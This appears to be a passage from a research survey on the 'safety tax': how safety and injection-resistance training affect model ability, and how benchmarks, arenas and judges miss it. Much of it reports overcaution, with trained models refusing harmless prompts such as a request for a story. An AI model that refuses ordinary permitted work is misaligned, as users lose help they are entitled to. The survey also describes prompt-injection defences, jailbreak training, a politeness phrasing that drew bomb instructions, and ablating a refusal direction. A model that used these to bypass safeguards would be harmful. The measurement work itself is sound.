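| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | SEP | AgentDojo | WASP |
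|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign | 38.7% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 45.9% |
| Partly improved method | 43.2% | 63.8% | 15.5% | 48.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 44.7% | 60.4% | 84.5% | 59.5% |

The third row shows a version trained on the model's own answers instead of SecAlign's outdated ones. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was one percentage point below the original model's, well within the margin of error of about ±3.4 points for 805 prompts, and its SEP score was slightly higher. Yet it completed only 15 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, compared with 58 before training. Someone who looked only at the two win rates would have concluded that the training did no harm.

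The hidden instruction had always come at the end of the attached text, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, a system prompt full of instructions comes first and the user's request comes last. The model returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The researchers ran AlpacaEval 2 without a system prompt, which probably explains why the fault hardly affected the score. They fixed the fault by placing about half of the hidden instructions at the start of the text, which gave the version in the last row.

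Meta-SecAlign scores far higher on AgentDojo than the original model, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. Three other models' scores fell by one or two percentage points after the training, so the gain isn't a general benefit of it. Meta-SecAlign's drop on WASP, from 62.2% to 59.5%, is a difference of one task.

Two benchmarks can also show very different losses for the same model. When Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, its win rate fell from 31.2% to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 51.4% to 44.1% on SEP. In Arena points, those are losses of about 4 and 51. Only 208 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts come with a separate text for the model to work on, whereas SEP was designed to test how models handle such texts. Most of AlpacaEval 2 therefore can't detect damage to the skill that SecAlign alters.

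### Higher win rates and more needless refusals

A second Meta project, AdvGame, trains models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project trains two models against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look harmless and harmless ones to look harmful. The defender has to tell them apart, answer the harmless ones, and respond to the harmful ones with safe information on a related subject. A language-model judge compares pairs of responses, and both models learn from its judgments.

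The table shows results for two small models. It also includes Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles, and a version of Llama that other developers had "abliterated", or altered to remove its refusals. The prompts counted under "Harmless prompts answered" are written in the style of jailbreaks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Harmless prompts answered | Successful attacks |
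|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 29.9% | 55.5% | 100.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen with AdvGame | 27.6% | 61.3% | 94.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 29.9% | 33.6% | 98.8% | 25.0% |
| Llama with AdvGame | 32.8% | 41.0% | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama with Self-RedTeam | 13.1% | 13.6% | 72.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama, abliterated | 27.2% | 24.1% | 99.6% | 64.5% |

After AdvGame training, Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by the equivalent of about 20 Arena points, while its Arena-Hard score rose by the equivalent of about 42. Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error, but the number of prompts implies roughly ±3 percentage points for each AlpacaEval 2 score and ±4 for each Arena-Hard score. The loss could therefore easily be due to chance, and the gain is borderline statistically significant.

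For Llama, both win rates rose, and the Arena-Hard gain is probably too large to be due to chance. But the trained model refused 30% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, up from about 1%. The researchers attribute this to a weak attacker that produced too few convincing examples of harmless requests in disguise. The same model refused slightly less often on a different set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. So the increase in refusals was specific to one kind of prompt, which is rare in both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

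The Self-RedTeam version of Llama refused 27% of these harmless prompts, nearly as many as AdvGame, but scored only 13.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with AdvGame's 41.0%. A reader couldn't tell from the win rates alone that the two models were about equally prone to needless refusals.

The abliterated model offers another check. If the original Llama had lost many comparisons by refusing, removing its refusals should have raised its win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both fell. The test is imperfect because the alteration also damaged the model, lowering its score on the MMLU exam from 69.3% to 65.5%. Still, the result fits the benchmarks' prompts, since neither AlpacaEval 2's general instructions nor Arena-Hard's technical problems give a model much to refuse.

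On a list of prompts with nothing to refuse, the filtered copy described earlier would score the same as the unfiltered version, so the benchmark would pass the fairness test that Arena fails. A fixed list of harmless prompts is therefore better than Arena for measuring only whether a model's ordinary answers got worse. But it can't show whether the model refuses the right things. If a paper reports only AlpacaEval 2 and a falling rate of successful attacks, its model might be declining anything that resembles a jailbreak.

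I also wouldn't take AdvGame's higher win rates as evidence that safety training made Llama more capable. Llama's MMLU score barely moved, from 69.3% to 69.1%. On harmless requests, the training rewarded whichever response a language-model judge rated more compliant, so the model had already been trained toward one judge's preferences when another judge scored it. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena data similarly raised Arena-Hard scores a great deal but not MMLU scores. AdvGame combines safety training with some helpfulness training, and the win rates reflect both.

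### Do judges mind refusals as much as people do?

On a list that included sensitive requests, how the judge rates refusals would matter. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) took the 49,938 Arena comparisons from the earlier study and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers that people had voted on.

Ethical refusals won only 8% of the human votes, but 31% with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama. Pasch describes this as a "moderation bias" in favour of refusals. The win rates alone exaggerate the bias, because people declare ties far more often than the judges do. Refusals lost 51% of the human votes, 50% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 58% of Llama's, so the judges mostly replaced ties with wins, though Llama also replaced some with losses. With ties counted as half a win, ethical refusals scored 28.5% with people, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with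 Llama.

Pasch also ran regressions like those in the earlier study, but without controlling for which models were competing. The table converts the results into votes, again counting each tie as half a vote. The figure for people is a little lower than the earlier 0.35.

| Change in an answer | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal instead of a normal answer | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
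| Technical refusal instead of a normal answer | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| Ethical disclaimer added | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| One standard deviation longer | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.13 |

If safety training made a model refuse ten more prompts in every hundred on ethical grounds and changed nothing else, its score would, by these estimates, fall by about 21 points with human voters, 14 with Llama as judge and 6 with GPT-4o. The drop with GPT-4o would be less than a third of the drop with human voters.

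Pasch suggests that the judges' own safety training leads them to treat an ethical refusal as good behaviour. Judges may instead be lenient because they don't need the answer, like people voting on somebody else's request, but then they should be lenient towards technical refusals too. GPT-4o penalizes technical refusals about as much as people do, and Llama penalizes them more, so Pasch's explanation is more convincing. A judge may also be reacting to something objectionable in the answer competing with the refusal.

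As a judge, Llama penalizes ethical disclaimers more than people do, and it rewards length more than twice as strongly as GPT-4o does. If safety training made a model's answers shorter and more hedged, the model's win rate could drop more with Llama as the judge than with human voters, even though Llama penalizes outright refusals less than they do.

### A judge that contradicts itself

An audit from October 2026 seems at first to show a judge with the opposite bias, one that votes against refusals even after calling them justified. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) examined the kind of labels developers use to train models on which of two responses is better. It used Llama 3.3 70B to judge 443 pairs. In the most common result, which occurred in 295 pairs, the judge preferred an answer it had called helpful to a refusal it had called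 justified.

That isn't what happened, because the judge never compared the two responses. It saw each one separately and gave it one of five verdicts. Lyu and Rahmani then turned the verdicts into preferences with a fixed ranking of their own:

1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The preference for helpful answers over justified refusals therefore comes from the researchers' ranking. It isn't evidence that the judge dislikes refusals.

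The 295 pairs do reveal a different fault. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, and under the researchers' rules, a request that justifies a refusal can't also make full compliance helpful. The judge must have treated the request as acceptable when it assessed the answer and as dangerous when it assessed the refusal. The researchers also tried having the same language model classify each request once, then applied that classification to both responses. Under the rules, this made the contradictory combination impossible, and it never occurred.

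The judge was also more lenient towards refusals than the alternative method, rejecting a response as an unjustified refusal in 125 pairs, compared with 359. A developer who used this judge to count needless refusals might find only about a third as many as the alternative would. Neither figure comes from human judgments, and the researchers selected the pairs in a way that makes them unrepresentative of requests in general.

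Lyu and Rahmani then trained a Google model, Gemma 4 12B, five times on each set of labels. The versions trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, while those trained on the other set refused 40.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5). Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The interval accounts only for random variation between training runs. Lyu and Rahmani counted refusals with a simple search for refusal phrases.

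The judge's labels led to more refusals, which is odd because they favoured a response labelled "helpful compliance" in 430 of the 443 pairs. The judge may have put that label on some refusals. In 20 pairs that the researchers set aside as ties, it labelled both responses helpful, even though the same language model had earlier classified one response in each pair as a refusal.

### The judge's instructions

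How a judge scores refusals also depends on its instructions. In AdvGame, the scoring guide for harmful requests gives a plain refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10 and a reply that redirects the user constructively 8 to 10. A judge using that guide would mark down blunt refusals that another judge might rate as ideal. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models similarly differ in how they score the wording of refusals.

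Jayarao and colleagues measured how instructions affected three small Qwen judges, using pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for judges in which one response in each pair is known to be better. On the safety pairs, they compared a basic prompt with one that also explained which refusals count as correct and which as needless.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Basic prompt | With the guide |
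|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| 4 billion | 84.2% | 95.3% |

The smallest judge did worse than chance with either prompt. The guide raised the other two judges' accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points. Asking them to reason before answering helped much less on these pairs, although it helped a lot on harder questions and on reasoning tasks. This makes sense because whether a refusal is right depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out the researchers' policy by reasoning.

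In Pasch's data, replacing the crowd with a language model therefore reduces the penalty for refusals but doesn't eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends on the judge, and changing the judge's instructions could make the penalty larger or smaller. Win rates from different judges can't be pooled into one estimate of how much models lose through safety training, even when the prompts are the same.

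Researchers can measure how much a language model judge penalizes refusals before relying on it, which isn't practical with a crowd. They could replace some of a model's answers with a stock refusal and have the judge compare the edited set with the original. Any gap beyond chance would be the judge's reaction to refusals. If they first sort the replaced answers by whether a stated policy calls for a refusal, they can also see whether the judge treats justified refusals differently from needless ones.

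## Testing ability before and after safety training

Researchers can test for ability loss by giving a model questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems, before and after safety training and comparing the scores. The scores don't depend on an answer's tone or on anyone's preference, so this method avoids most of the problems with voters and judges.

### Two versions, the same questions

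In the simplest design, the two versions differ only in their safety training and answer the same questions under the same settings. A refusal counts as a wrong answer unless the researchers record it separately. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its accuracy is

(1 − r)a

Suppose accuracy, with refusals counted as wrong, falls from 80% to 72% after safety training. If the model refused nothing, it makes more mistakes than before. If it now refuses 10% of the questions, it still gets 80% of the rest right. Researchers should also compare the two versions on only the questions that both answered, because the refused ones may have been unusually easy or hard.

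*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that its models refused at most one in 1,000 questions from the MMLU exam, too few to explain a visible change in the score. Counting partial refusals requires finer categories. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) used a language model to sort responses to harmless requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and measured ability with separate benchmarks.

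### Why a control is needed

Almost any further training can make a model worse at something it learned earlier. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on harmless data (school maths, sentiment labels or code), and both became easier to trick into harmful answers. Safety training can weaken other skills in the same way, but a simple before-and-after comparison counts the whole loss as an effect of the safety content, including any part that other training could also have caused.

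A third version of the model separates the two effects. Researchers train this control for just as long and on just as many examples, but on material unrelated to safety. The total loss then splits into two parts:

original − safety-trained = (original − control) + (control − safety-trained)

The first bracket is the forgetting that any such training would cause, and the second is the cost of safety itself.

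The control should resemble the safety data in everything but content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides a good example from research on a related problem, in which training on narrow harmful data such as insecure code can spoil a model's behaviour elsewhere. All but one of the harmful datasets have a control with the same prompts and format but different answers. Most controls barely changed the models' behaviour, but one model shifted by 0.275 on the researchers' scale after training on secure code, more than the 0.233 reported for the harmful datasets overall. Without the control, the researchers would have blamed the insecure code for that model's whole shift.

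Comparing against a control can also make the cost look bigger. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) taught models to refuse harmful requests while an attack distorted the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. As a control, they also trained one small Google model, Gemma 2B, the same way but without the attacks. The table shows how Gemma 2B's scores changed, in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions.

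| Test | Trained with attacks | Trained without attacks | Effect of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.4 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| ARC, easy questions | −2.6 | +9.4 | −12.0 |
| ARC, hard questions | −4.4 | +10.7 | −15.1 |

Training with attacks lowered the score on the hard questions by 4.4 points relative to the original model and by 15.1 points relative to the control. The attack-trained model and the control both learned to refuse, so comparing them measures the effect of the attacks, not of safety training as a whole. The control's ten-point gain over the original model from practising refusals is also odd enough that someone should repeat the run before relying on it.

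The control must also come at the same stage of training. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers taught models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions they couldn't answer. General ability fell substantially when the safety examples came first, but held up when they came second.

### Large losses in reasoning models

The best-known measurements have no such control. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason, and gave it safety training with five passes over 1,000 examples. They tried two sets of examples. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning.

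| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

AIME and MATH500 are sets of competition maths problems, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before the model learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. The AIME has only 30 problems, and three of them account for nearly half of that 7-point loss.

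Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when a model is trained for one and then the other. Their results for two more models cast doubt on this. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training but became no safer: its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA after the same training, though its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data may do less damage when it resembles the model's own writing.

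Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They showed the model each safety example and asked it to put the reasoning and the answer in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. Then they trained the model on the result in the usual way. The table covers a smaller model, s1.1-7B, and three sets of safety examples. Reasoning is the average score on four tests, and safety is the average share of safe responses on three.

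| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original wording | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, the loss shrank from 39 points to 9 while the model stayed nearly as safe. On the larger s1.1-32B, reasoning fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original wording, and safety rose from 27.6% to 97.0%. With the new wording, reasoning fell to 60.1% and safety rose to 93.9%.

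The reworded set is a partial control because it keeps the safety lesson roughly constant while changing the presentation. Most of the loss from DirectRefusal must therefore have come from the presentation. Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to the distance between the examples and the model's own style, but rewording also replaced one short, repeated piece of reasoning with varied reasoning, which may be what helped. Rewording helped much less with STAR-1.

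These figures also seem to vary a good deal between runs. When the researchers increased the DirectRefusal data from 100 to 600 examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, with 600 examples throughout, rewording all of them raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% results should match, because both used 600 examples without rewording, but they differ by almost 13 points.

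*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training makes "inevitably". One of Xie and colleagues' results suggests otherwise. Using a lighter method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the rest alone, they trained s1.1-7B on the reworded examples. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning went from 57.8% to 59.2%. (The matching run with the original wording left the safety scores exactly where they had started, so it probably taught the model nothing and can't show what the rewording contributed.)

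### Protecting skills during training

Other researchers leave the safety examples alone and change how the model learns from them. At each step, training works out a direction, g, in which to move the model's weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, whose method of protecting general skills came up earlier, also work out the directions that matter for a small sample of general tasks. If u is one such direction, scaled to length 1, they replace g with

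g − ⟨g, u⟩u

where ⟨g, u⟩ measures how far g points along u. The subtraction removes that part, so a small step should leave the sampled tasks almost unaffected. They do this for each direction and recalculate the directions every few steps. A hundred or two hundred examples per direction were enough.

On Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds of ordinary safety training cut the score on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions, from 64.3% to 51.9%. With the subtraction, the score was 64.0%. This is a much fuller recovery than on Llama, where the method regained about three of ten lost points. Qwen's safety score on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 44.8% to 95.5% with ordinary training and to 97.1% with the subtraction. But its MMLU score fell more with the subtraction, from 73.5% to 70.6%, than with ordinary training, which lowered it to 72.1%.

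The headline result is an "average gain" that rises from 34.0% to 42.7%. This is the mean percentage change on ten tests, four of them safety tests, so it isn't a measure of ability. Recalculating it from the individual scores shows that about 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do advise readers to look at the separate tests rather than rely on the average.

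In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar subtraction, but only when the safety step would make the model worse at reasoning (when ⟨g, u⟩ is negative, where u is the direction that improves reasoning). They train with reinforcement learning, using a language model to score each response for safety and usefulness, and mix in maths and coding problems with checkable answers. The table shows results for three DeepSeek reasoning models. Accuracy is the average of five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, and safety is the average of eight scores.

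| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 60.8% | 94.3% |

(For the 14-billion model before training, the published average is 65.80%, but the eight scores behind it average 60.8%.)

They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, which makes this one of the few tests on a very large model. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, and its rate of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%.

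On average, then, the tax has nearly vanished, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, falling from 39.8% to 33.7%. Small gains on three other tests offset a little under half of that loss, and averaging over five tests reduced the rest to 0.7 points. Comparing the finished model with the original also favours the method, because the safety training included maths and coding practice. To isolate the effect of the safety data, the researchers would need to compare the finished model with one given only that practice. Their derivation defines the tax of a single training step this way, by comparing it with a step on reasoning data alone, but the main results use the original model as the baseline.

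Small losses like these are hard to tell from chance unless researchers repeat the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained each version three times. A new safety method scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU than a standard one, depending on the model, and repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so the losses are probably real. But both versions had safety training, so the losses reflect the difference between two safety methods, not the full effect of safety training.

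### Safety material from the start

Researchers can also teach safety during the model's first training on general text, which avoids a separate stage that might overwrite earlier skills. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. When given thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, the model trained with the documents chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without them. Most of the difference remained after both models received the same training as assistants.

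The safety tax mentioned earlier was a drop of two to four percentage points in the average of seven tests, depending on when the documents were added. Tice and colleagues call this a marginal effect on general capabilities. That's fair for the average, but when the documents were present throughout, scores fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on easy science questions and from 0.66 to 0.55 on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Adding them only near the end avoided the drop in the science score but lowered MMLU from 0.53 to 0.47.

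Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much of the few-point loss was chance. They had a natural control, a model trained on just as many documents about AI systems that behave badly, but the comparison doesn't include its ability scores. If that model lost the same few points, the cause would be the synthetic text and not its message.

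### Needless refusals that accuracy tests miss

A model can keep its score on every one of these tests and still refuse harmless requests. XSTest measures how often a model does this, using prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as ones that use "kill" to mean stopping a program. OR-Bench does the same on a much larger scale, with about 80,000 prompts that language models wrote.

Xhonneux and colleagues showed in 2024 that an accuracy test can be badly misleading. A model trained with R2D2, an earlier method for resisting attacks, scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr, a comparable model without that training. When they gave both models 40 harmless requests, Zephyr answered all of them, but the R2D2 model answered only 17 and refused a request to tell a story.

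The way researchers run the tests explains the contradiction. A chatbot normally receives each message with markers at the start and end of the user's turn, and it has learned to behave as an assistant when they are present. The standard versions of MMLU and ARC leave the markers out, so the model treats the question as text to continue. ARC also only compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the markers back, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, or 5.4%. If it would otherwise have got 61.7% of those right, the refusals alone would lower its score by about 3 points.

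By 2026 some researchers were reporting all the relevant measures together. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares several methods of making models resist attacks. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy is the average of six question-answering tests. Chat quality is the score out of 10 that a language model gave the replies on MT-Bench, a set of short conversations. The last two columns give the share of prompts that Llama answered from XSTest and from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

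| Version | Accuracy | Chat quality | XSTest answered | Alpaca answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.2% | 6.4 | 98% | 98.9% |
| CAT | 62.1% | 5.3 | 18% | 85.0% |
| LAT | 59.1% | 6.1 | 60% | 97.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 60.8% | 5.5 | 70% | 96.5% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 61.0% | 6.1 | 92% | 98.3% |

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed CAT, a form of continuous-attack training, in the same paper that exposed R2D2. CAT has the highest accuracy in the table, above even the original model, but it refuses most of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

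The Alpaca column matters more for an arena because its prompts are closer to what people usually ask. After CAT, the model left 14 more of every 100 of these prompts unanswered. We estimate from Pasch's data that each refusal loses the model about a third of a vote, so these refusals would lower its arena score by about 34 points, slightly more than the 30 in our running example. Someone who saw only the arena score might conclude that the training had damaged the model's abilities, though the accuracy column shows no such damage.

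The good XSTest result for Coalson and Hong's own method deserves less weight because they used 200 XSTest prompts in training and tested on 50 others from the same benchmark. With 50 test prompts, each also accounts for two percentage points of the score.

SAVeR² has the same gap between accuracy and refusals. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average refusal rate on three tests of harmless prompts from 4.7% to 47.7%. The trained model's safety scores match those of the version that had lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, so the two results almost certainly describe the same model. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless but alarming prompts to the training, refusals fell to 22.3%, and the average safety score on two of the safety tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

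Training can also reduce refusals without clearly affecting ability. To reduce needless refusals, researchers in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the refusal statement from each safety example and kept only the explanation of what was wrong with the request. Scores on six ability tests showed no consistent change.

### Lost or withheld?

A wrong answer, an empty reply and a refusal all score zero, but the developer may need to fix them differently. A model that can no longer solve the problem has to learn the skill again. If it still can but doesn't, a small change may be enough to get it to use the skill.

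The cheapest check is to ask differently. The R2D2 model that refused "Tell me a story" would answer if the user began with "Could you please". Its ability to write stories was intact. The harmful requests in its training data had mostly been blunt commands, and it had learned to refuse the grammar. (The same politeness got it to explain how to build a bomb.)

A model that has forgotten everything can still guess on a multiple-choice test, so a score well below chance suggests another problem. MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, usually offers ten options, so guessing should earn about 10%. After training on R1-ACT in its original wording, Xie and colleagues' model scored 4.3%, so it must often have failed to give any usable answer. It may have refused, or it may have reached the 5,000-token limit before finishing. The limit could also explain why the model scored only 28.7% before this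 training.

The maths results offer a similar clue. Xie and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the trained models' replies to maths problems and the original model's. They attribute this to the trained models repeating safety phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". If the models gave such replies to maths problems, some of the apparent loss of reasoning from DirectRefusal was refusal. The researchers didn't count refusals on the maths test, so we don't know how much of the loss they account for.

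When a model attempts a question and fails, that is better evidence of lost ability. Huang and colleagues asked a reasoning model for a particular Spanish swear word, and it worked out the answer. After SafeChain training, the model still tried and offered other vulgar words, but couldn't find the right one. One example proves little, but counting such failures over a whole test would be informative.

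If rephrasing doesn't bring an ability back, researchers can train the model a little further on plain, complete answers to easy questions, using too few to teach the subject, and then repeat the hard test. A quick recovery would suggest that the model had the ability all along. The original model should get the same extra training, in case the examples raise its score too.

None of these studies ran quite that test, but Xie and colleagues showed that very little training can switch refusals on. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for a thousand. They infer that the model could already recognize harmful requests and that the training mostly activated this ability. Needless refusals increased just as quickly. The original model answered every harmless XSTest prompt, but after ten examples it answered only 51.8%, about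 the same as after a thousand. A similarly small number of examples may be able to turn refusals off.

Coalson and Hong confirmed in four models that blocking a single direction in a model's internal activity makes it stop refusing harmful requests. An evaluator could also block that direction and test the model's abilities again. The results would need careful interpretation, because blocking can itself damage the model. According to *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, the direction is also active on harmless prompts in Llama 3 8B, so removing it may put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

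### Small models and narrow tests

Most of these results come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the models at the top of Arena. The training also often differs from a developer's. Huang and colleagues trained a finished model on 1,000 safety examples and nothing else, going through the set five times. Tice and colleagues followed an open recipe for later training that mixes about 150,000 safety examples into more than two million conversations, so the model keeps training on other tasks while it learns to refuse. The 31-point loss is therefore a poor guide to how much ability a commercial chatbot loses through safety training.

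The developers of those chatbots could settle much of this by testing a released model against a version trained without refusal training. None of the leading laboratories seems to have published such a comparison. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) comes fairly close. It compares two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and the same data for everything except safety training. But both versions had the same amount of safety training, one to refuse and the other to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. Anthropic's paired releases, Fable and Mythos, differ in the safeguards around the model, not in its training.

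Relying on checkable answers also limits what researchers can test. They can test maths, code and multiple-choice science this way, but not wedding speeches or advice on a difficult conversation with a parent. A model could become much worse at both without losing a point on MATH500. These tests also wouldn't have caught InstructGPT's claim that nobody could predict what a cannonball does to a pumpkin, which arena voters would have noticed at once.

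## Scoring refusals and conduct apart from answer quality

Arena's voters notice evasive or tiresome answers, which exams don't measure, so their votes are worth keeping if Arena can remove the effect of refusals from the score. Its rating model already includes terms for length, formatting and two biases in its newer votes, and Arena could add one for refusals.

### A term for refusals

The expanded model is

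logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ(r_A − r_B)

The logit is the log-odds used in style control. Each model has a score, θ. For each prompt, r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the effect of a refusal on the log-odds of winning. When both models answer, the last term is zero and the log-odds depend only on the scores. θ therefore estimates how much voters like a model's answers when it gives them.

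In a hypothetical example, 1,000 voters compare a new version of a model with the old one. The old version answers every prompt, while the new one refuses 80.

| Prompts | Votes | Won by new version | Win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version refused | 80 | 8 | 10.0% | −382 |
| Both answered | 920 | 449 | 48.8% | −8 |
| All | 1,000 | 457 | 45.7% | −30 |

Without the extra term, the new version trails by 30 points. With it, the gap in θ is 8 points and γ is −2.15, so a refusal lowers a model's rating by a further 373 points on the prompts where it happens. Refusals therefore account for about 22 of the 30 points. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about ±22, so the new version's answers may be no worse.

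With only two versions, this is the same as discarding the refusals. But a leaderboard has hundreds of models, and estimating a single γ from all their refusals causes two problems. First, the formula still includes the refusing model's θ, so it predicts that a strong model's refusal will beat a given answer more often than a weak model's refusal, even if both consist of "I can't help with that". Second, a model that refuses more bluntly than most will lose more often than γ predicts, and the fit will attribute part of the difference to the quality of its answers.

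One way to avoid this is to attribute every refusal to one extra player with its own score, so that a refusal can't affect the θ of the model that wrote it. Comparisons in which both models refuse should be left out, because the two r's cancel and a choice between two refusals would count in the fit as evidence about answers that neither model gave.

Using a single γ also means assuming that voters mind all refusals equally. An evaluator could instead apply a stated policy to each prompt to separate needless refusals from justified ones, and give each kind its own term. Anyone willing to label the refusals could try this now, since LMArena's ranking software and about 140,000 of its votes are public.

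### Judged only on what it answers

A model can raise θ by refusing the prompts it is bad at. Suppose a model wins 55% of votes on easy prompts, which are 80% of the total, and 30% on hard ones, for an overall win rate of 50%. Safety training then makes it refuse every hard prompt but changes nothing else. If refusals win 10% of votes, the overall win rate falls to 46%, a drop of 28 Elo points. But θ rises by about 35 points because it now depends only on the easy prompts. Both numbers are wrong as measures of ability, since the model could still answer the hard prompts as well as before.

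Arena had a similar problem with Agent Arena, its leaderboard for models that carry out tasks with tools. One score measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, and another measured whether it fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Both covered only cases where something had gone wrong, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. In September and October 2026, Arena redefined them to include successful commands and turns as well. It could do this because the successes were on record, whereas a refused prompt has no answer to score.

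Publishing the refusal rate beside θ at least warns the reader, because a gain of 35 points looks much less impressive next to a refusal rate that has risen from zero to 20%. The rate doesn't show which prompts the model declined or whether it was right to decline them, so the evaluator should report needless and justified refusals separately.

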